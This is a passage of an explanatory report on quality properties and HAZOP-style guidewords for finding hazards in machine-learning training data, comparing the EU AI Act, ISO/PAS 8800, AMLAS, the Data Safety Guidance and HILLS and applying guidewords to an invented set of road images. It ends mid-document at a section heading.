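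The European Union postponed these obligations in a regulation signed on 8 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment left the quality criteria unchanged but moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

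One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which are European standards that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date, shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. It covers quality management in organisations, so developers still have no harmonised standard that sets, for example, a limit on label errors.

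Article 10 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves detailed requirements for them to the laws on those products. The European Union gave machinery the same treatment in 2026. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write the relevant aviation rules. The article does apply directly to high-risk medical devices, but the European Commission may limit this where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. A company developing a pedestrian detector for a car would therefore look first to vehicle law, and could use ISO/PAS 8800 for more detailed guidance.

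### The same words with different meanings

ISO and IEC also publish ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. Its first four parts appeared in 2024. Part 2 defines a long list of quality characteristics and ways to measure them. Many of the characteristics come from an older standard for ordinary databases, which affects what the terms mean.

In the table below, "named" means that a document includes the property but does not define it in a way that distinguishes it from the others. The EASA column is based on the agency's 2026 summary and the contractors' study, so EASA's full guidance may include properties whose cells are empty here. The table leaves out the medical guidance because it is not organized by property.

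| Property | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI Act, Article 10 | EASA | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Match with the environment and equipment | – | Named | – | Named | Operating domain |
| Representativeness | Part of relevance | Match with the distribution in the domain | "Sufficiently representative" | Named | Named | Operating domain |
| Completeness | Coverage of the domain | Coverage and filled-in fields | Complete for the intended purpose | Coverage of the domain | Values, records and labels present | Coverage: operating domain. Blanks: data alone |
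| Accuracy | Errors from measurement, preprocessing or labelling | Mainly label quality | "Free of errors" | Controls on labelling | Closeness of values to the true ones | Labelling rules and a sample to recheck |
| Correctness | Part of accuracy | Match with the real-world thing | Part of "free of errors" | – | Part of accuracy | Knowledge of what was recorded |
| Balance | Numbers in each class or feature | – | Part of "appropriate statistical properties" | – | Named | Counts: data alone. Target: intended use |
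| Independence | Separate team for verification data | Little leakage between datasets | Independent evaluation with test data | – | – | Comparison of the datasets; collection records |
| Integrity | – | No corruption | – | Protection of datasets | – | Original files or processing records |
| Temporality | – | Ageing, drift and updates | – | Monitoring for drift | Currentness and timeliness | Dates; changes in the domain |
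| Traceability | Data generation log | Named | Origin of the data | – | Named | Records |
| Verifiability | – | Named | – | – | Similar to auditability | Records and test procedures |

"Completeness" is the word most likely to mislead a team, because ISO/IEC 5259 and AMLAS use it differently. If the pedestrian dataset has only 4,000 of the 20,000 night images but every image has a label and a time, it is complete in the sense of ISO/IEC 5259 and incomplete in the sense of AMLAS. If it has all 20,000 night images but no recorded times, the reverse is true. ISO/PAS 8800 requires both kinds of completeness. They are connected in practice, because without the times the developers would need another way to show that the night images are there. A worksheet should therefore say "fewer night images" or "missing recording times" rather than "less completeness".

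"Accuracy" causes a different confusion because it has several meanings. The Qualcomm researchers' account of ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes the accuracy of a label from correctness, which includes how well the data records the scene. A blurred photograph with a perfect box around the pedestrian could therefore have an accurate label but poor correctness. AMLAS covers both under accuracy. In general machine learning usage, accuracy also means the share of a model's answers that are right, which is not a property of the dataset. A HAZOP team is safer using narrower parameters such as "label value", "box position" and "sensor reading".

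Some differences are mostly in how the properties are grouped. For example, AMLAS includes representativeness under relevance, which Hawkins defines as how representative the data is of the operating environment and the vehicle. Other gaps matter more. ISO/PAS 8800 includes temporality, which covers data that was suitable when developers collected it but has since gone out of date, and none of the four AMLAS properties covers this. AMLAS includes balance, which is not among the nine properties from ISO/PAS 8800 and can conflict with representativeness, as with the rare wildlife signs in the AMLAS example.

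The team can measure very few of the properties from the data alone. A script can count blank fields, images per class and exact duplicates across datasets, but whether 4,000 night images are too few depends on when the car will run. For relevance, representativeness and coverage, the team needs a description of the operating domain before it can apply a guideword. To check integrity, traceability and much of independence, it needs records of how the developers collected and processed the data. To check label accuracy, it needs labelling rules and someone to recheck a sample.

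### Which documents require a hazard analysis?

ISO/PAS 8800 has the most direct requirement. Developers must analyse the dataset itself and check whether its insufficiencies could violate a safety requirement. The medical guidance also calls for hazard identification, but for the whole device, with data management as one source of risk.

Neither AMLAS nor ISO/IEC 5259, a standard for measuring and managing data quality, requires a separate search for hazards in the dataset. EASA expects developers to connect their evidence with the aircraft's safety assessment, but the contractors' study assesses data qualities, not the hazards that could result from them.

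Article 10 falls somewhere in between. It requires data to be examined for biases that could affect health and safety, which is a limited form of hazard analysis, but it does not prescribe a method or explicitly extend this examination to other defects. A HAZOP could supply some of the evidence. For example, a worksheet line on missing night images could record both an insufficiency for ISO/PAS 8800 and a data gap for Article 10, if the team had also traced the possible effect of the missing images on a safety requirement.

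## Which guidewords does the Data Safety Guidance apply to data?

The *Data Safety Guidance* names qualities that data should have and provides guidewords to apply to them. AMLAS and the EU AI Act also name such qualities, but they provide no guidewords. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for engineers, academics, suppliers and regulators, wrote the guidance. According to the club's *Data Safety Initiative* page, the group first met in January 2013 because its members thought that safety standards contained too little about data. The guidance is meant for every industry and every kind of data, including nautical charts, railway signal layouts and images for training a tumour detector.

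The current edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) is version 4.0, which has three volumes. Volume 1 contains the requirements and defines 24 data properties. Volume 2 explains how to meet the requirements and has two chapters on AI and machine learning. Volume 3 gives background. Version 3.7 (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2025) has 23 properties and lists the guidewords for each one in a table. The club describes the process as substantially the same in both versions.

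### The properties

The 24 properties fall roughly into four groups.

| Concern | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Integrity, completeness, consistency, continuity, accuracy, resolution, fidelity (or representation), Goldilocks |
| Time and order | Timeliness, lifetime, priority, sequencing |
| Access and disposal | Format, availability, accessibility, intended destination (or usage), suppression, disposability, clarity |
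| Checking and explanation | Traceability, verifiability, history, analysability, explainability |

"Goldilocks" means that there is neither too much data nor too little. Version 4.0 added one property, "Clarity". Data lacks clarity when the people who need the data do not know that it exists or where to find it. For instance, a team short of night images might not know that colleagues recorded some for another project.

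The working group does not claim that the list is complete. It treats the loss of a property as the usual source of a hazard, and what counts as a loss depends on how the data is used. For example, five-year-old road images may be timely enough for learning what pedestrians look like but not for learning current road signs.

Each property belongs to a "data artefact", which can be any item or collection of items that gives a useful view of the data. The artefact could be the whole training set, the labels alone or only the night images. The choice of artefact affects which defects a team will find.

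### How to read a guideword pair

Integrity and completeness are good qualities, so the main guidewords in version 3.7 describe ways of losing them. For integrity, a team considers a loss, then a partial loss, then the other guidewords in the row. In an ordinary HAZOP, by contrast, the parameter is neutral, and "less flow" is a deviation only because the designers intended more.

"Loss" appears in all 23 rows, "partial loss" in 22 and "incorrect" in 21. The other guidewords are "multiple", "insufficient", "too early", "too late", "too much", "too little", "spurious", "loss of sequence", "loss of skills" and "loss of tooling". The table below shows seven of the rows, and its last column applies one guideword from each row to an invented set of road images.

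| Property | Meaning | Guidewords | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Correct, true and unaltered | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple | Partial loss: a software fault attaches some labels to the wrong images |
| Completeness | Nothing missing or lost | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, insufficient | Partial loss: 16,000 of the 20,000 planned night images are missing |
| Consistency | Follows one common view, for example of units | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late, loss of sequence | Loss: some labellers mark construction workers as pedestrians and others do not |
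| Accuracy | Enough detail for the intended use | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, insufficient | Insufficient: the software rounds the edges of boxes to the nearest 50 pixels |
| Timeliness | As up to date as required | Loss, partial loss | Partial loss: some images predate a new type of crossing |
| Fidelity | How well the data matches the real thing | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late | Partial loss: simulated pedestrians do not look like real ones |
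| Goldilocks | The right amount of data | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, too early, too late, too much, too little, spurious | Too much: thousands of nearly identical frames come from one journey |

Some pairs, such as "partial loss of completeness", are clear enough, but others are hard to interpret. "Incorrect completeness" might mean that a dataset looks complete because blank images fill the gaps. "Multiple integrity" and "too early fidelity" are harder still, and the tables do not define the individual guidewords. A more detailed version of the table adds a column of "considerations", but these are mostly near-synonyms for the property. For completeness they include "whole", "entire", "finished" and "certified". These words may help a team think about what completeness means, but they do not explain how "multiple" would apply to it.

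The timeliness row is short and does not include "too early" or "too late". Both are in the row for availability, which concerns whether people can get the data when they need it. A team that wants to know what happens if new images arrive after training has begun will find a better prompt in the availability row.

The 23 rows contain 132 pairs. A team that treated the dataset and six pipeline steps as separate nodes would have 924 pairs to discuss, so the leader would need to select the useful ones in advance, as in other HAZOPs. The team also has to turn each pair into a concrete deviation. "Partial loss of completeness" could mean missing images, missing labels or missing recording times, which have different causes and remedies.

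After finding a risk, the team rates its severity and likelihood. The Data Safety Guidance combines these ratings into a data safety assurance level from 1 to 4, which indicates how rigorously the developers should demonstrate the property. A single death counts as "major", the second-highest of five severity levels. Likelihood depends on how directly a data failure leads to an accident, how heavily the system relies on the data, and how easily people can prevent, detect or correct errors. The team uses the lowest likelihood that any of these five factors supports, but may count only safeguards that are already in place.

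This rule gives a lot of weight to a single safeguard. Missing night images could lead fairly directly to an accident, yet a team could rate the likelihood as low because it had an easy way to prevent the shortage, such as counting images by hour before training. That rating may be fair, but a team could also justify a low rating by citing a test set that has the same shortage and so is unlikely to reveal the problem.

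### How "Goldilocks" entered the list

The Data Safety Guidance had no property covering the amount of data until version 3.4 (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2022). That version added the property "Goldilocks" and the guideword "insufficient" to deal with problems in communication between systems.

The group gives the example of a high-speed data link that connected several safety-critical systems. A device on the link failed and began to transmit random noise. The receivers' error checks, which compare a message with extra digits calculated from its contents, were designed to catch occasional errors. Random noise rarely passes such a check, but this link carried so much of it that several false messages passed every second, and the resulting behaviour was potentially lethal. To illustrate with invented figures, if one random message in 65,536 passed and the link carried 300,000 a second,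 the receivers would accept four or five false messages every second.

A HAZOP in 2020 had shown that the guidewords could miss this kind of failure. The team used guidewords from an earlier edition, and its facilitator realised that the team had not identified system overload or some failures that can follow when a system correctly detects and rejects bad data. The team had not considered what would happen if the system kept rejecting data for a long time.

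This is good evidence that the old list had a gap, but weaker evidence that the new words fill it, because the group does not report that anyone repeated the study with them. The account is only a footnote, and it does not identify the system or give the number of failures that the team missed. The facilitator also noticed the omissions without the new guidewords, so an experienced person may matter as much as the list.

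Prolonged rejection can also occur in a data pipeline, as when the cleaning script deletes dark frames. Each deletion may look reasonable on its own, and the problem becomes visible only after thousands of frames have gone. The guideword "too little" prompts the team to ask how much data remains after cleaning, as well as whether the script removes bad frames.

By version 3.7 the Goldilocks row also included "spurious", which fits the false messages well. The name Goldilocks comes from a folk tale that is not well known everywhere. In version 4.0 the group mentions a similar Chinese idiom, that doing too much is as bad as doing too little, and encourages readers to choose names that suit their own culture.

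### Which problems destroy which properties?

Version 3.7 also has a table that matches 17 common problems with the properties they could destroy. A cross means "potential loss of property". The table below gives the number of crosses for eight of the problems.

| Problem | Meaning | Properties at risk, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | The data has gaps, which people may or may not know about | 23 |
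| Falsification or misinformation | Someone creates, changes or deletes data in a way that misleads others | 23 |
| Transformation | Filtering, converting or combining data alters it or loses its history | 23 |
| Disassociation | Several records exist where there should be one | 18 |
| Biasing | The way people collect or handle data distorts it systematically | 12 |
| Ageing | The data becomes invalid as the world or the system changes | 11 |
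| Defaulting | A placeholder passes for a real value | 7 |
| Volume | There is too much data to handle in the time available | 4 |

About half the cells in the full table have a cross. A row with 23 crosses doesn't help a team decide where to look first, because it rules nothing out. The rows for ageing and biasing are more useful, since each rules out about half the list. Some crosses are also hard to explain for a training set. For example, accessibility means that only the right people can see the data. Missing road images would hardly let the wrong people see the remaining ones, although missing access records might. The crosses also don't show how likely or serious a loss would be.

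The descriptions of the problems are probably more helpful than the crosses. Defaulting is a good example. If a camera's clock fails and the software records every time as midnight, a count of images by hour will show plenty of night images even when there are very few. A team relying on that count would miss the shortage. The group suggests adding a flag to show whether such values are valid.

Two of the group's examples concern machine learning. Under biasing, the group warns that synthetic images for training self-driving cars may be unrealistic. Under interpretation, which covers wrong conclusions from data, it warns that recorded training data may lack critical unusual cases.

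The guidance also describes 38 accidents and incidents in which the group thinks data played a part, and names the data properties lost in each. In one, Covid-19 test results went missing in England in 2020. In another, in 2014, default settings recorded children on a Qantas flight as adults, so the aircraft's recorded weight and balance were wrong and it exceeded its take-off safety speed by about 25 knots. The group lists this as a loss of completeness and fidelity. In 2006, a Comair aircraft tried to take off from the wrong runway and 49 people died. The group attributes the error to out-of-date airport charts and lists it as a loss of timeliness and completeness.

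These cases show that losing a property can contribute to real harm. But the group calls its selection arbitrary, and it assigned the properties afterwards, so the cases cannot show whether a team using the guidewords would have found the problems in advance. None of the 38 involves training data. An out-of-date chart can mislead a pilot directly, but an out-of-date training image has an effect only through what the model learns from it and many other images.

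### Applying the guidewords to a labelled training set

The scheme finds some defects in a training set easily. It finds others only if the team chooses its artefacts carefully.

| Defect | Closest property | Does the property point to it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developers lose night images after collection | Completeness | Yes |
| The developers never planned enough night images | Fidelity | Yes, if the team compares the data with the operating domain |
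| One class has too few images | Goldilocks | Only if the team examines that class separately |
| A label is wrong | Integrity, accuracy or fidelity | Yes, but no single property covers it |
| Labellers follow different rules | Consistency | Yes |
| The images are out of date | Timeliness | Yes |
| Training and test sets contain neighbouring frames from one video | None | No |

The Data Safety Guidance has no property for **class balance**. The closest are fidelity and Goldilocks. Checking fidelity can be misleading for rare classes such as wildlife signs, because a dataset that matches real roads will contain few of them.

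Goldilocks works better, but only if the team applies it to parts of the dataset separately. A set of 100,000 images may be the right size and still contain only 50 of one sign. If the team treats the images of each sign as a separate artefact, it can find the shortage by applying "too little". The guidance allows this, but the guideword table doesn't prompt teams to do it.

**Label correctness** has the opposite problem, because several properties could cover it. If a photograph of a pedestrian is labelled "cyclist", the data lacks integrity because it is not correct and true, and it lacks fidelity because the label does not match the person in the picture. Whether it lacks accuracy depends on the definition. The list of properties defines accuracy as having enough detail, but the glossary in version 4.0 defines it as closeness to a true value. A team could record the same wrong label in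 all three rows, or skip it in each row, assuming it belonged in another. Teams would avoid both mistakes by treating the labels as a separate artefact and agreeing in advance to record wrong labels under integrity.

The guideword Consistency applies to labels as well as to the units of measurement its definition mentions. Labellers who disagree about how to label construction workers lack a common view, and an analyst can use the guideword to find this disagreement even if nobody has decided which label is right.

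The scheme has no property for the independence of the training and test sets. A team could stretch "intended destination", which concerns sending data only where it should go, to cover a test image that ends up in the training set. It would not naturally cover two frames of the same pedestrian, taken a moment apart, with one in each set.

Other properties fit operational data better than training data. Priority concerns delivering data in the right order, which matters for an alarm but seldom for a collection of separate photographs. Disposability means that people can permanently remove data when required, but a model already trained on a photograph may retain some of its influence after they delete it from the training set. These gaps are unsurprising in a scheme for every kind of data. Other researchers have since written guidewords specifically for learning pipelines.

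Explainability may be the hardest property to achieve. The group defines it partly as the ability to establish how data, and especially a change to data, affects a system and to explain this to the people concerned. Version 4.0 gives machine-learning training data as an example. The effect of a change usually appears only after training, so much training data lacks explainability by this definition, even when every image and label is correct. A team could record this limitation once for the whole dataset, then run experiments on the changes that matter most to safety.

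### What the guidance advises about machine-learning data

Version 3.7 has a short appendix on machine learning that names bias, sufficiency and accuracy as concerns, but only accuracy is among the 23 properties. "Unbiased" appears among the considerations for integrity, accuracy and fidelity, and "sufficient" among those for the Goldilocks property. In a passage about false statements by chatbots, the appendix also advises developers to check that training data is diverse and balanced. A team that used only the guideword table could therefore miss concerns that the document raises elsewhere.

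Much of the advice is about rare events. Engineers try to make dangerous situations uncommon, so recordings of normal driving may contain none. Staging them may be too dangerous or expensive. A model not trained on such situations may handle them badly, and tests that leave them out will not reveal the weakness. Simulation can supply more examples, but the group warns that too many could make the model worse in ordinary "sunny day" conditions. "Too much" is therefore a useful guideword for rare events as well as for the size of the whole dataset.

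The group also recommends that developers:

- include realistic sensor faults in the training data, such as those due to fog, temperature or ageing;
- measure how well the training data covers the intended operating domain, and cover every situation that the safety tests require;
- avoid common sources, simulators and tools across datasets, especially between training and validation data;
- put datasets under formal change control;
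- have a process for extending the system when it meets situations that nobody foresaw.

The third recommendation partly makes up for the lack of an independence property. A team following it would not take validation images from the same journeys as its training images. "Validation data" here means what AMLAS calls verification data.

The appendix does not specify how much data is enough. The group says sufficiency is hard to quantify, and that there is no agreed way to decide when further improvements to the data would no longer be reasonable. It considers statistical evidence, such as millions of miles of representative driving, but urges caution because other safety-critical industries have generally found such evidence too weak. It refers readers to AMLAS for a method of building a safety argument about a model.

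The advice on safeguards is also less developed for training data. Version 3.7 divides safety-related data into 25 categories, including data for training a model. Its detailed tables of safeguards cover only five categories, none of which is training data. The group encourages users to add others. A shorter table of 13 general measures applies to any data, and recommends that developers always document where the data came from and whether it suits its use.

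Version 4.0 has stricter requirements for anyone who claims to follow it. They must analyse the key properties for failures that could lead to safety risks, assess the effect of missing or hidden data, and identify unintended behaviour that malicious data could cause. The last requirement would cover poisoned training data. The requirements do not prescribe a HAZOP, so a team could use another method if it recorded how it identified the risks.

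Language models fit the scheme less well. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2024) judged that most of their known hazards arise from society, the wider system or the algorithm, and so fall outside the scope of guidance on data. It thought biasing, interpretation and arguably falsification could still apply. In version 4.0, the group lists further work on machine learning and language models among its plans.

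## Which guidewords have been written for machine learning, and which pairs are useful?

HILLS, a version of HAZOP for systems with learned components, has guidewords for the stages at which developers collect, label and prepare data. Qi and colleagues introduced the method in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* and tried it on an underwater robot that must find and enter a dock by itself. The robot plans its path using positions that YOLO, an object-detection model, gives from its camera images.

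### HILLS and the underwater robot

HILLS divides the system into three levels, and the team carries out a HAZOP on each. The system level includes the user, the hardware and data transmission. One deviation there is "no action", which can lead to an erratic trajectory because the current pushes an idle robot off course. The "ML-lifecycle" level covers the development of the model, and its nodes include data collection, labelling, data preprocessing, the choice of training settings, and deployment. The "inner-ML" level covers the layers of the trained model, one by one or in blocks.

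Qi and colleagues call problems at the lower two levels "latent hazards" because these problems cannot lead directly to an accident. They redefined three ordinary guidewords for these levels and added five.

| Guideword | Status | Meaning in HILLS |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Redefined | A definition or setting is incomplete |
| Less | Redefined | There is a smaller amount of data |
| More | Redefined | There is a large amount of data |
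| Wrong | New | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | New | A data value or flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | New | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | New | An outside attacker changed the data |
| Incapable | New | Nobody can label part of the data |

Several of these words overlap. For example, an image too murky to label could count as "incomplete" or "incapable". "Perturbed" differs from "wrong" mainly in its cause, and Lihou advises keeping causes and deviations separate in ordinary HAZOPs.

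The published worksheet is an extract. Its entries for data are below, with the two mitigations for each labelling deviation combined in one cell. "Data washing" means data cleaning.

| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make labelling mistakes | Keep the classifier's accuracy or reliability for critical objects above X; sanity-check the true answers and label attributes |
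| Labelling | Incapable label | Low prediction accuracy | The data is incomplete | The same two measures |
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Detection based on the data's provenance |
| Data preprocessing | Part of data washing | Incorrect data ranges | Incomplete data washing | Consistency check, for example of value ranges |

Both labelling deviations list "low prediction accuracy" as the consequence, which could follow from almost any data defect. Naming the objects the robot will get wrong would be more useful. The robot might steer towards a rock if labellers often marked rocks as docks, or never find a dock if they overlooked docks in murky water. The two deviations also have the same mitigations, although a wrong label needs correcting and an unreadable image needs replacing or leaving out. In the preprocessing row, the cause repeats the deviation.

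The team connects the levels by looking for shared guidewords. For example, "no localisation" means the robot loses its estimate of its position, and the team would ask whether this is causally related to "no action" at the system level. Guidewords with related meanings, such as "no" and "part of", can also link the levels.

Qi and colleagues accept that this works only in "the ideal case", where experts choose identical words, since two experts may describe the same cause differently. Their worksheets suggest that a shared word can also link a cause to the wrong consequence. "Wrong label" shares a guideword with "wrong value" at the system level, but the consequence of "wrong value" is a loss of communication, which a bad label would not cause. A bad label could make YOLO misclassify an obstacle and so contribute to a crash, but no shared word connects the label to that outcome.

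Qi and colleagues also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items linked to it. With real probabilities, a team could estimate how much a contaminated dataset raises the chance of a later failure. The published fragment uses only illustrative numbers and covers security threats, not labelling mistakes. They regard using such a network in practice as an open challenge.

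### Other lists, and the evidence for them

Ryan Conmy, who co-wrote HILLS, later went back to the ordinary guidewords. In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) examined data for a model that predicts whether someone with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of hypertension. They read "more" as over-representation of a group, "less" as too few examples, and "part of" as missing values. They took "early" and "before" to mean that a measurement was out of date by the time of diagnosis. They could not interpret "as well as", and did not find they needed any new words.

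Their database had more than 42,000 rows and 14,000 features, too many features to discuss one by one. They kept 20 that were frequent and related to diabetes, filled in the missing values, and trained a model to rank the features by importance. The published worksheet covers the top-ranked feature, body mass index (BMI). This was a practical way to choose a node, but it required training a model first, and no guideword could reveal a problem in a feature they had dropped.

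The consequences are more specific than those in HILLS. For instance, if BMI values are missing, the model may perform poorly for patients with a high or low BMI. But the worksheet has some confusion between columns. The row on an over-represented ethnic group lists over-diagnosis by the model as the cause and the group's dominance in the data as the effect, which looks like the wrong way round. Ryan Conmy and colleagues also interpret "reverse" as the opposite diagnosis, which is a model error, not a deviation in the data.

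The largest list, from *CV-HAZOP* in 2015, is older than both. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues looked for everything that can make an image difficult for computer vision, from glare to repeated patterns, to check whether test images include enough difficult cases. They applied 17 guidewords to 52 parameters, such as the intensity of a light source. The 884 combinations yielded 947 entries, because some had several meanings. Nine experts worked on the list for a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

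Much of a general list like this will not apply to a particular task. Six experts reviewed the list for stereo vision, in which software estimates distance using two cameras. They found 289 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not judge the other 106 from the existing test data.

The experts then marked examples of the relevant entries in three public test datasets. Six stereo algorithms had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as over whole images. Randomly placed patches of the same size were about as easy as whole images, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. In a test of five datasets and nine algorithms, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) also found that images with listed hazards tended to be difficult.

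These results are good evidence that the list describes real difficulties, but weaker evidence for the guidewords, because Zendel and colleagues did not compare the marked areas with areas experts had picked without the list. The experiment also tested algorithms on difficult images rather than training models on defective data.

There seems to be no published trial in which independent teams apply one of these lists to the same training data, so nobody knows how often two teams would find the same defects. In *CV-HAZOP*, which came closest, at least three people covered each part of the system and then compared their findings, but the published result is the merged list, with no measure of their agreement.

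Many researchers have chosen other methods for machine learning. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives FMEA and STPA as the main examples. Three HILLS authors also used STPA in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), where their method uses control loops to show how each stage of development handles data. STPA can identify effects far from the dataset. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), analysts applied it to the training data of image generators, and one concern they identified was that filtering by English words could influence how language changes.

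### A matrix for training data

The two tables below apply the eleven IEC guidewords to eight parameters of the road images. The invented design intent is 100,000 images, in short video clips from ten British cities. It includes 20,000 night images, and no image should be more than two years old. Of the people in the images, 90% should be pedestrians and 10% cyclists. A dash means the pair has no useful meaning.

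| Guideword | Number of examples | Coverage | Class proportions | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No images | No night images | No cyclists | No record of the source |
| More | 150,000 images | Snow scenes, though the car will not run in snow | 30% cyclists | Half the images from one city |
| Less | 60,000 images | 4,000 night images | 2% cyclists | Three cities |
| As well as | Duplicates among the images | Same as "more" | An unplanned class, such as mannequins | Simulated images among the real ones |
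| Part of | Same as "less" | Night images from lit roads only | – | Same as "less" |
| Reverse | – | – | Cyclists outnumber pedestrians | – |
| Other than | – | Motorways instead of city streets | Proportions from accident records instead of traffic | German cities |
| Early or late | Some images arrive after training starts | – | – | – |
| Before or after | – | – | – | – |

| Guideword | Label value | Label presence | Age | Order |
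|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Same as "no" for label presence | A pedestrian without a label | No recording date | No frame numbers |
| More | A box 30% too large | Two boxes on one pedestrian | Five-year-old images | – |
| Less | A box that cuts off an arm | Labels on only 90% of pedestrians | Newer images than planned | – |
| As well as | "Pedestrian" and "cyclist" on one person | Labels on posters of people | Old images among the new ones | Frames from another clip |
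| Part of | Same as "less" | Labels on nearby pedestrians only | – | Frames missing from a clip |
| Reverse | "Pedestrian" and "background" swapped | – | – | A clip that runs backwards |
| Other than | "Cyclist" on a pedestrian | – | A wrong recording date | Shuffled frames |
| Early or late | A box where the pedestrian was half a second ago | Labels arrive after training starts | Same as "more" or "less" | – |
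| Before or after | – | – | Images from before a new type of crossing | Same as "other than" |

Of the 72 cells, 44 contain a distinct deviation, seven repeat another cell and 21 have no useful meaning. Another team would fill some cells differently. "As well as" is useful here, although Ryan Conmy and colleagues had no interpretation for it. This may be because extra objects and labels are easier to imagine in images than in a table of BMI values. The order column matters only because the images form clips, and most of it would be empty for separate photographs.

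Most of the new words in HILLS add little to this matrix. "Wrong" means much the same as "other than", and "incomplete" is close to "part of". "Incapable" is more useful, because a pedestrian too blurred to label needs a different remedy from one that a labeller overlooked. An attacker could cause almost any of the deviations, so a team could consider attacks in the cause column instead of using a separate guideword.

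### Which pairs are worth discussing?

Forty-four deviations are still a lot for one dataset. A pair is most useful if it passes four tests:

1. **Clear intent.** Someone can say what the data should have been like.
2. **Difference.** No neighbouring pair describes the same defect.
3. **Detection.** The team can find the defect with a practical check.
4. **Remedy.** The defect calls for a different repair from its neighbours.

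The next table applies the tests to ten pairs.

| Pair and deviation | Clear intent | Difference | Detection | Remedy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less + coverage: 4,000 night images | Yes, with a target | Overlaps with "part of" | Count by hour | More night drives | Keep |
| Other than + label value: "cyclist" on a pedestrian | Yes, with labelling rules | Yes | Recheck a sample | Relabel | Keep |
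| No + label presence: unlabelled pedestrian | Yes, with labelling rules | Yes | Recheck whole images | Add the label | Keep |
| As well as + number: duplicates | Yes | Yes | A script finds exact copies | Delete the copies | Keep |
| Before + age: images predate a new crossing | Yes, with a list of road changes | Partly overlaps with "more" | Compare dates | Film the new crossings | Keep |
| Reverse + label value: swapped labels | Yes | A special case of "other than" | Look at a few images | Correct the script | Keep |
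| Less + number: 60,000 images | Rarely, as few teams know how many are enough | Yes | Count | Unclear which images to add | Apply to subgroups |
| Other than + proportions: accident records | Only after choosing a standard | Overlaps with "more" and "less" | Compare with the standard | Choose again or resample | Settle before the study |
| Reverse + proportions: more cyclists than pedestrians | Yes | No | Count | Same as "more" | Drop |
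| Less + age: newer images than planned | Yes | Yes | Check dates | Usually none | Drop |

Missing labels need particular care in object detection. If labellers overlook a pedestrian, the label file looks the same as one for an empty road, so neither a script that searches for blank fields nor a team that rechecks only existing labels will find the mistake.

"Less coverage" and "part of the population" are the clearest case of overlap. If the images show adults but no children, the data has less coverage than intended and represents only part of the pedestrian population. A count by age group would reveal the defect under either name, and the remedy is to film children. "Part of" is still useful because it makes the team consider which group is missing, but the team should record the defect only once, as "no images of children".

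Deviations in class proportions overlap because the proportions add up to 100%. If cyclists rise from 10% to 30% of the people, pedestrians must fall from 90% to 70%, so "more cyclists" and "fewer pedestrians" are the same deviation. The team could record whichever class matters more to the hazard, but it should look at the counts before choosing a repair. Deleting surplus cyclists or adding pedestrians would restore the balance, but only adding pedestrians gives the model more of them to learn from.

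A pair that overlaps with another can still be worth keeping if its remedy is different. For example, swapped labels are a special case of wrong labels, but if a conversion script swapped two codes, one correction repairs thousands of labels. A team that had only considered careless labellers might pay people to redo them all.

### Guidewords first, or quality properties first?

A team could instead start from a list of quality properties and ask whether the data has each one. This takes less time, since AMLAS has only four properties and explains why each one matters. The results are also easier to use as evidence, because standards and laws state their requirements as properties. But a broad word such as "accuracy" does little to help a team think of particular defects. A team checking accuracy would probably look for wrong labels but might not think of labels on posters.

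Guidewords are better at prompting such ideas. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP over FMEA and fault trees partly for this reason and partly because it works when little is known about a system at the start. Some of their guidewords about time fitted cameras poorly but led the analysts to problems they thought would otherwise have been hard to find.

The drawback is a long discussion that depends heavily on who takes part. Guiochet warns that results become questionable when there are too many or too few guidewords, and that the number of combinations can become unmanageable.

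Guidewords can only find deviations in the parameters that someone has chosen, so the UK Ministry of Defence overstates their reach when it describes them as ensuring "complete coverage of all possible problems". For example, the matrix above has no place for neighbouring frames that end up in both the training and test sets, because all eight parameters describe a single dataset. Adding the property "independence" from ISO/PAS 8800 would fill that gap, but adding more guidewords would not.

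It is therefore probably best to take parameters from a property list and then apply guidewords to them. The Data Safety Guidance already combines the two, though it produces many pairs that would fail the four tests. For the road images, independence would become a ninth parameter, the separation between training and test clips. "No separation" could mean that the same clips are in both sets, and "part of" could mean that the clips differ but come from the same journeys. A script that looks for exact copies would find the first defect but miss the second, because finding that one requires a record of each clip's journey.

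## What happens when data is missing, excessive, unrepresentative or out of date?

After a HAZOP team writes "no images of children" in the deviation column, it must work out the consequence. Data defects affect a model by changing which errors count in training and by how much. A missing case has no influence on the weights, a duplicated one counts twice, and an outdated one pulls the model towards conditions that no longer hold. Most of the measurements below come from medicine, where researchers have large collections of X-rays and dated patient records.

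### Missing cases

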